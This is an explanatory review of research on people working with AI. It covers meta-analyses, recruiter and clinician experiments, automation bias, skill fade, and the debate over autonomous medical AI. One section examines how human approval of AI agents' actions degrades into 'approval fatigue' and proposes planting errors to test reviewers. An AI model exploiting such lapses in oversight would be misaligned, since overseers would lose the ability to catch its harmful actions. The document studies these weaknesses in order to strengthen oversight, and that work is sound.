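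Most of these systems predate current chatbots. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI in which AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

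The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of the results therefore show whether AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the second figure to −0.20.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

One explanation for the disappointing results of combining people with AI is that good AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. In a simple version, a recruiter can check an application carefully and always get it right, but the effort is worth it only if the AI's advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Replacing an AI that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time therefore makes her decisions worse, because she goes from checking everything and making no mistakes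 to checking nothing and making mistakes in 5% of cases.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications, the first 12 for practice. They had to decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the instructions told them which.

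Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed its advice less often. Dell'Acqua reports that they also made better decisions, but this difference was statistically significant only on a score that accounted for their confidence. Collins calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. He doubts that another experiment would find the same small difference between the two AI groups. He also points out that the instructions praised the stronger AI more warmly, so the wording could have affected recruiters as much as the stated percentages did.

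The much larger gap is between 74.4% and the 85% recruiters would have achieved by accepting everything the stronger AI recommended. In the model, a recruiter who pays attention is always right, but in the experiment, recruiters working alone were less accurate than even the weaker AI, so their attention helped little. Carelessness matters more in work where an attentive person can do better than the machine on at least some cases.

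More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI, but worse with the stronger AI and with the AI that was always right. They were more willing to go against the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is often wrong.

### Doctors and chatbots on written cases

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors worked through written descriptions of real patients, some with access to a general-purpose chatbot. Access to the chatbot didn't significantly improve their scores. The median score was 74% for doctors using conventional resources and 92% for the chatbot alone. One suggested reason the chatbot didn't help doctors more was that many of them didn't know how to question it effectively.

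Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a chatbot designed for the task, using the same cases and scoring. It gave its own assessment of each case, compared this with the doctor's, and criticised both. Seventy doctors worked through up to six cases each. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer awarded points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

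Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources. They scored 82% when they consulted the chatbot after forming their own view, and 85% when they consulted it first. The chatbot alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot alone and either group of doctors using it, but they graded only 30 of its answers, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

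The chatbot also made very low scores less common, which matters more for safety than a small change in the average. But it sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Among those who consulted it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

Written cases put the doctors at a disadvantage. They pasted the whole description into the chatbot, so they had no information about the patient that it lacked. Garber and colleagues' proof suggests that a reviewer in that position can contribute only better judgement. A doctor in the room might see that the patient is confused or in more pain than the notes suggest, but only studies with real patients can show how much that helps.

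### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

These are the accuracy figures from the experiments, with the doctors' figures showing the share of available points:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Job applications, weaker AI | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Job applications, stronger AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% |
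| Written medical cases, AI consulted second | 75% | 87–90% | 82% |
| Written medical cases, AI consulted first | 75% | 87–90% | 85% |

When a person has the final say, they can correct the AI's errors or introduce new ones:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + errors corrected − errors introduced

People corrected 17 more errors than they introduced per 100 bird pictures, while recruiters with the stronger AI introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected per 100 job applications.

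They probably did so because disagreeing with a more accurate machine is weak evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose a recruiter who is right 72% of the time works with an AI that is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 35 of every 100 applications, and the AI will be right on about 24 of those. The recruiter should therefore overrule the AI only when she has a specific reason, beyond the disagreement itself, to think it is wrong about that application.

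*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten sets of judgements from earlier studies, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first answer, and they kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.

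People correctly disagreed with the AI in 21% of all cases and incorrectly in 13%. Per 100 cases, they corrected about 10 of the AI's errors but introduced about 14 by rejecting good advice, so their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's alone.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them by one measure. Yet showing the radiologists the model's results didn't improve their average accuracy. They gave its output too little weight, and seeing its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

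### Giving each case to one or the other

If people are poor at deciding when to follow advice, an organisation can make that decision for them by dividing the work. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the radiology study, proposes that AI read the X-rays for which its confidence is high and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are unsure.

There is still little experimental evidence for dividing work between people and AI. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. In the 2026 update, they found more synergy in experiments with some division of labour. They regard this as something to test in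 future experiments, because they compared many features of the studies, and the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways.

Dividing cases by confidence also requires an AI whose confidence helps predict whether its answers are right. This is why, in the earlier example, two almost equally accurate systems needed humans to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same target. The comparison comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI. The systems answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

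Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But in the half of cases where each was most confident, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time and Sonnet 5 83.7%. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly, so it needed fewer reviews to reach the target of 76%. Across all 16 systems in the study, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

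No clinicians reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is optimistic given how people performed in the other experiments. If reviewers were right less than about 80% of the time, the arrangement with GPT-5.4 would fail the test for the 76% target, while the one with Sonnet 5 would still pass at 68%.

Confident mistakes would still go unreviewed. Sonnet 5's arrangement had an estimated overall accuracy of 85.6%, which implies that about 11 wrong answers in every 100 cases would take effect without anyone seeing them.

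Dividing cases between people and machines may also make the people's remaining work harder. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the most difficult ones while their expertise declines. This is an opinion article and doesn't measure the effect, but a short experiment would miss the problem it describes.

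### Combining independent judgements

An organisation can have a person and the AI judge every case separately, instead of dividing the cases between them. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which neither has access to the other's answer. If the two answers match, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

In all ten sets of judgements, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about 4.5 points. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given without AI, and did not try the method on live cases. A real tiebreaker who knows that two others have disagreed might behave differently.

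The method amounts to a majority vote between the AI and two people, although the second person votes only when needed. If the people are each right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where both people are right. The second covers cases where only one is right and the AI's answer matches that person's.

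If two people are each right 80% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 91.2% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. When two such people agree, they are right 94% of the time, so they should be allowed to outvote any AI less accurate than that. But people who are barely better than chance make the vote much less accurate than the AI alone. In one of the ten sets, which again concerned fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the formula gives the vote an accuracy of about 70%.

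Doing better than people who receive AI advice is also easier than doing better than the AI alone. The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. In 100 average cases, the method would therefore correct about six of the AI's errors and introduce about six others, making it roughly as accurate as the AI alone. It would cost much more, since one person has to judge every case and a second has to judge between 22% and 49% of them.

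The method also catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who receive advice do. In every 100 cases, it accepts about eight more of the AI's correct answers but also about four more of its wrong ones. Giving people advice is better, despite its lower accuracy, if accepting a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. An organisation that chose between the two on accuracy would catch fewer of the mistakes it may be paying reviewers to catch.

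Keeping the judgements independent also takes some care with the machine. In the trial with 70 doctors, Everett and colleagues instructed the chatbot to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of its assessments, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared 48% of the time when the doctor's answers were already in the conversation, compared with 3% when the chatbot went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot should therefore withhold the doctor's answers until the chatbot has given its own.

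### The errors that average scores leave out

Most of these experiments measured average performance, often with a single accuracy score. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is inadequate for work such as reading X-rays or deciding on bail, where a few errors may be extremely harmful. They write that including people may be desirable even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided people reduce "the number of rare but very undesirable errors". They suggest scoring each arrangement by the expected cost of its errors, as the break-even inequality does.

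In the fake-review experiment, people working with AI were four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, which amounts to 1,000 extra errors in every 25,000 reviews. If a disastrous error did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and we ignore the cost of people's time, including them would still be worthwhile as long as they prevented more than one disaster in every 25,000 reviews.

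These experiments are too small to show whether people meet that standard. Some of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used as few as 15 different images, and others used as many as 500. Even a set of 500 cases has only about a 2% chance of including a failure that happens once in 25,000. To learn whether people would catch such a failure, experimenters usually have to add one deliberately.

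## Experiments on whether reviewers notice the machine's errors

Planting errors in a machine's output tests a worry that long predates modern AI. In the early 1980s, as computers took over the running of industrial plants, engineers automated what they could and left operators mostly to watch the automatic controls and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gives people the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it.

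An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring a screen may be a novice again. He takes over only when something is wrong, when he needs more skill than usual and must know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack their skills.

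Laboratory studies found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to check those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

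Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If so, training a competent reviewer costs more as the machine improves. A reviewer who approves every decision is busier than a plant operator, but if 9,999 of every 10,000 approvals are correct, the work is nearly as uneventful.

### Complacency and automation bias

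Psychologists have studied this problem under two names. *Automation complacency* usually means that people who are supposed to monitor a machine don't check it often enough. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, such as a diagnosis, without enough independent checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and explained them together in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A doctor with a full waiting room works under these conditions, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments.

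Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, or to overlook something because the machine gave no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment on each. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

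In the other experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, if a hospital expects its staff to find the cancers that a detector misses, the staff may find fewer of them than they would have with no detector.

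People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### An AI that slowly stopped working

In these experiments, most of the machine's advice was good. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a reliable system breaks down. In it, 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, were asked to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. According to the instructions, the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that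 and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound wave shown on the screen also didn't match the recording.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

These results could support either keeping human reviewers or removing them. When the AI was working, the physicians' decisions were about nine percentage points less accurate than its advice. When it had failed completely, a fully automated system would have got every case wrong, while the physicians still got 58% right. If the AI were always in one of those two states and all errors were equally bad, physicians would raise overall accuracy only if it was broken more than about 13% of the time. But half of the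 recordings were normal and half abnormal, so tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. An alarm that led the hospital to switch the AI off would have helped more than the physicians' corrections, because they were more accurate on their own than with the failed AI.

### Biased and flawed advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged from written descriptions and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3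 points.

The harm from bad advice was thus about four times the benefit from good advice. On these figures, the advice would still help clinicians on average if it were biased in fewer than about one case in five. But if the model were always biased for one group of patients, those patients would be worse off despite the average gain.

Doctors who know more about AI might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

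Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to graders who didn't know which group each physician was in. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The course therefore didn't fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but it may have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

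We can't use these experiments to estimate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work, because the machines in them were wrong far more often than any system that people would consider running without a reviewer. Reviewers of a system that fails once in 100,000 cases might see only correct output for years, and would probably be less alert than someone who has just seen several mistakes. But some rare failures, such as a tenfold overdose, may be much easier to spot than a plausible misdiagnosis or a slightly wrong mammogram rating.

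*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written at work by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart. This is some evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It doesn't show that they would have noticed a serious error, because accepting correct advice can produce the same notes as ignoring it.

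### What happened when people had to judge first

A popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Half of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had to do this and could then revise their answers, but it didn't improve their accuracy overall. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, although the difference between the groups' patterns over all four blocks was statistically significant.

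The physicians' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings explains the fall. They were abandoning correct answers after the AI disagreed with them. Their confidence in their first answers also fell as the experiment went on. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the machine.

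Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on medical AI, lists four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, and their answer was final. But they lacked accurate knowledge of the system because the figure they had received no longer applied.

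Judging before seeing the AI's answer could still be useful to someone who looks at all the answers together. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on 30% of cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on 75% of cases with one that is always wrong. One physician with ten cases might attribute the extra disagreements to chance, but a hospital that counted them across all 24 physicians would see the change almost at once. If physicians see the AI's answer first, their disagreements are a much weaker signal, because some of them will have accepted its answer.

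Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they were unlikely to work out either figure.

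### Explanations and warning lights

Another common proposal is to give reviewers explanations of the model's output. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images sometimes made the fault visible, for example by showing that the model was relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Even so, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with the explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

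A more direct warning worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from a newer chatbot, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The colours were based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

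The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. The light also depends on the other models recognising the error, and they may be good at spotting errors like these, which researchers inserted deliberately. If all the models shared a fault, the light would be green for a wrong answer, and a physician might check it even less carefully than without the light.

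Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She also proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

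### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software. They counted only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without it. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. The rate fell to 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

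A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it. The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

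| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, but its own interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies could be consistent with a modest loss. The studies also counted different kinds of growth.

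Beginners might even learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

Colonoscopy is a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctor still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did about 180 examinations each with the software. Neither that trial nor the Polish study shows what happens to people who spend years approving a machine's conclusions without reaching their own.

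### Approving what AI agents propose

Users are now asked to review the actions of many *AI agents*, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention, which they call "approval fatigue". They cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that training later agents on users' careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that users should have stopped.

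Their position paper recommends deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers and training in recognising fatigue, but doesn't test whether these would help.

A high approval rate could mean that users have stopped checking or that the agent rarely does anything wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A perfect reviewer blocks those 20 and approves the other 98%. A reviewer who blocks every fiftieth request without reading it also approves 98%, but stops fewer than one harmful action on average.

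To tell these reviewers apart, an organisation needs to know what share of harmful actions and what share of harmless actions each one blocks. Checking a random sample of approved actions would be enough in this example, because about one in 50 of the careless reviewer's approvals is harmful. If harmful actions were much rarer, the organisation would have to recheck a huge number of approvals to find any.

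Planting errors is then more practical. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) proposes that any executive who relies on human oversight should plant errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. With agents, the software would also have to stop a planted action from taking effect if the reviewer approved it.

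Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by artificially making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer only added to their work. An organisation could reduce the loss of trust by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one soon afterwards, so that they don't blame the machine for it. Frequent tests would still make reviewers more alert than in normal work, so the measured catch rate would be too high.

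### Three dangerous errors and 5,000 ordinary ones

Even a reviewer who catches some dangerous errors may not be worth having. Suppose a system makes 1 million decisions, of which 10 are dangerous errors. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 30% of the dangerous errors and overrides 0.5% of the correct outputs. She prevents 3 dangerous errors and adds about 5,000 ordinary ones.

Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, she does more good than harm only if a dangerous error is more than about 1,700 times as bad as an ordinary one. Most people would probably accept about 1,700 unnecessary second scans to prevent one death. But a bank should not refuse about 1,700 loans that would have been repaid to avoid one bad loan that loses it 100 times as much as each refusal.

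The answer also changes with her performance:

| Reviewer | Dangerous errors prevented | Net ordinary errors added | How many times worse a dangerous error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 5,000 | 1,700 |
| Catches 60% of dangerous errors | 6 | 5,000 | 830 |
| Wrongly overrides only 0.1% of correct outputs | 3 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Also corrects 3,000 of the system's 10,000 ordinary errors | 3 | 1,950 | 650 |

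Doubling the reviewer's catch rate helps less than cutting her wrong overrides to a fifth. Training that only encourages reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore backfire, because it may raise wrong overrides as well as catches. If the time she spends on each check is counted as a hundredth of an ordinary error, checking adds the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary errors, and the ratio in the first row rises from about 1,700 to 5,000.

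Some of her wrong overrides may also be dangerous. If just one in 1,000 were, she would cause about 5 dangerous errors while preventing 3. This risk depends on what an override does. Replacing one drug with another can kill a patient, while asking a colleague to look at the case usually just takes extra time.

The organisation could therefore let her refer cases but not change the decision herself. In the original example, she would refer about 5,003 of the million cases. If the colleague judged 90% of those correctly, the two of them would prevent 2.7 dangerous errors on average and add about 500 ordinary ones, so a dangerous error would have to be only about 185 times as bad as an ordinary one for their review to do more good than harm. This assumes the colleague judges each case independently, which is more likely if he doesn't know what the machine or the first reviewer decided.

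## Trials and studies with real patients

In most of the experiments described so far, the answers did not affect anyone's treatment. But whether doctors should stay involved depends on what happens to real patients, and that question set off a public argument in American medicine in August 2026.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote the JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with his research assistant, Abe Baker-Butler; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health. They argue that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen,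 because AI keeps improving while doctors who rely on it lose skill. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor assigned to correct its errors will probably make care worse.

That last step is based on the pooled experiments in which people lowered the performance of a better machine, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the cause the four propose. In about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrusted an algorithm's advice and overrode it even after learning that it was more accurate, and highly trained experts did so most. The four also point to chess, where programs alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs by 2017. But a chess program has complete information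 about the board, while a medical system may lack relevant facts about a patient.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They also mention a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features, where a reviewer would be most useful.

In 2023, Nayak and colleagues ran a trial with only 32 patients who had type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The software followed dosing rules that doctors had chosen, and it could speak to patients every day, which few clinics can do. The trial shows that automating a narrow, repetitive task can help patients, but it compared the software with ordinary care, not with a doctor using the same software.

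The authors' commercial interests are a reason to check how they chose their evidence. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, among other AI companies. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes the publishing critic Kent Anderson, who called the article "basically an ad in editorial clothing". But not all of Khosla's interests favor removing doctors. In an earlier co-written article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he disclosed an investment in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants.

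### Doctors and doormen

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the JAMA article criticises, answered in an essay called *On Straw Men and Doormen*. The doorman works at a hotel whose managers think his job is to open the door, so they replace him with an automatic door to save his wages. They notice only after he has gone that he also called taxis, recognised guests and kept troublemakers out. Wachter thinks doctors do a lot of similar work that nobody measures, such as noticing that a patient hasn't understood the instructions or can't afford the drug.

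He concedes much of the JAMA argument. He writes that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene "may sometimes get in the way." But he doubts that patients can curate the facts themselves, because they usually don't know which ones matter. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which members of the public received a written medical scenario and consulted a chatbot about it. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the full scenario, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time.

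Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in September, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the people in the Oxford study were reporting someone else's symptoms. One scenario described the worst headache of the patient's life, but a participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". They argue that a person who actually had that headache would have described it properly.

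That criticism of the headache example is fair, but the general point still holds, because patients also leave out facts they consider irrelevant, such as a new herbal remedy. A system can make up for this by asking good questions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, in which expert physicians rated how well it and human doctors drew out patients' complaints. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time and the doctors 50%. However, the patients were actors, who had the important facts ready for anyone who asked.

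Their other objection is that a doctor, unlike a doorman, may do harm by staying. They cite an estimate that American doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home had prescriptions for drugs unsuitable at their age. These failures are serious, but they mostly involve doctors working without such AI. Software that can recognise an unsuitable drug can also warn the doctor who is about to prescribe it. To justify removing the doctor, they need to show that doctors who receive the warning still do worse than the software would alone.

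One weakness of the doorman argument is that anyone can claim a worker does valuable things that nobody has measured. Researchers could test that claim in a trial without listing those things. If doctors' unmeasured work keeps patients healthier, patients with a doctor will do better than patients with AI alone. Reassurance and trust might not affect health, so researchers would also have to ask patients about their experience. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that the practice of medicine is "an art", and he would probably still object that diagnosis is only part of medicine.

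### What the 461 visits compared

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main evidence from real care is a study of an online urgent-care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 461 past visits. Before each visit, the patient answered about 25 questions in a chat with software from the company K Health, which also used the patient's medical record. If its confidence was high enough, the software recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the decision.

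The AI's recommendation fully matched the doctor's in 262 of 461 visits. Other physicians rated both recommendations in the remaining 199 visits and in some of the matching ones. They rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal and 67.1% of the doctors', according to JUCM, a journal of urgent-care medicine. In 111 of the 199 disagreements, they judged at least one recommendation inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's recommendation was worse in 71 of those visits and the AI's in 40.

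By those ratings, letting the AI decide would have improved care overall. But in the 40 visits, the doctor's decision was better than the AI's, and a fully automated clinic would have used the AI's decision anyway. The figures of 71 and 40 also don't show which errors were more dangerous.

The doctors in the study may not have read the AI's advice, though Emanuel and Baker-Butler present the result as a defeat for doctors who had it. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* points out that the doctors had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and that the study did not record whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior researchers, called this its "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*.

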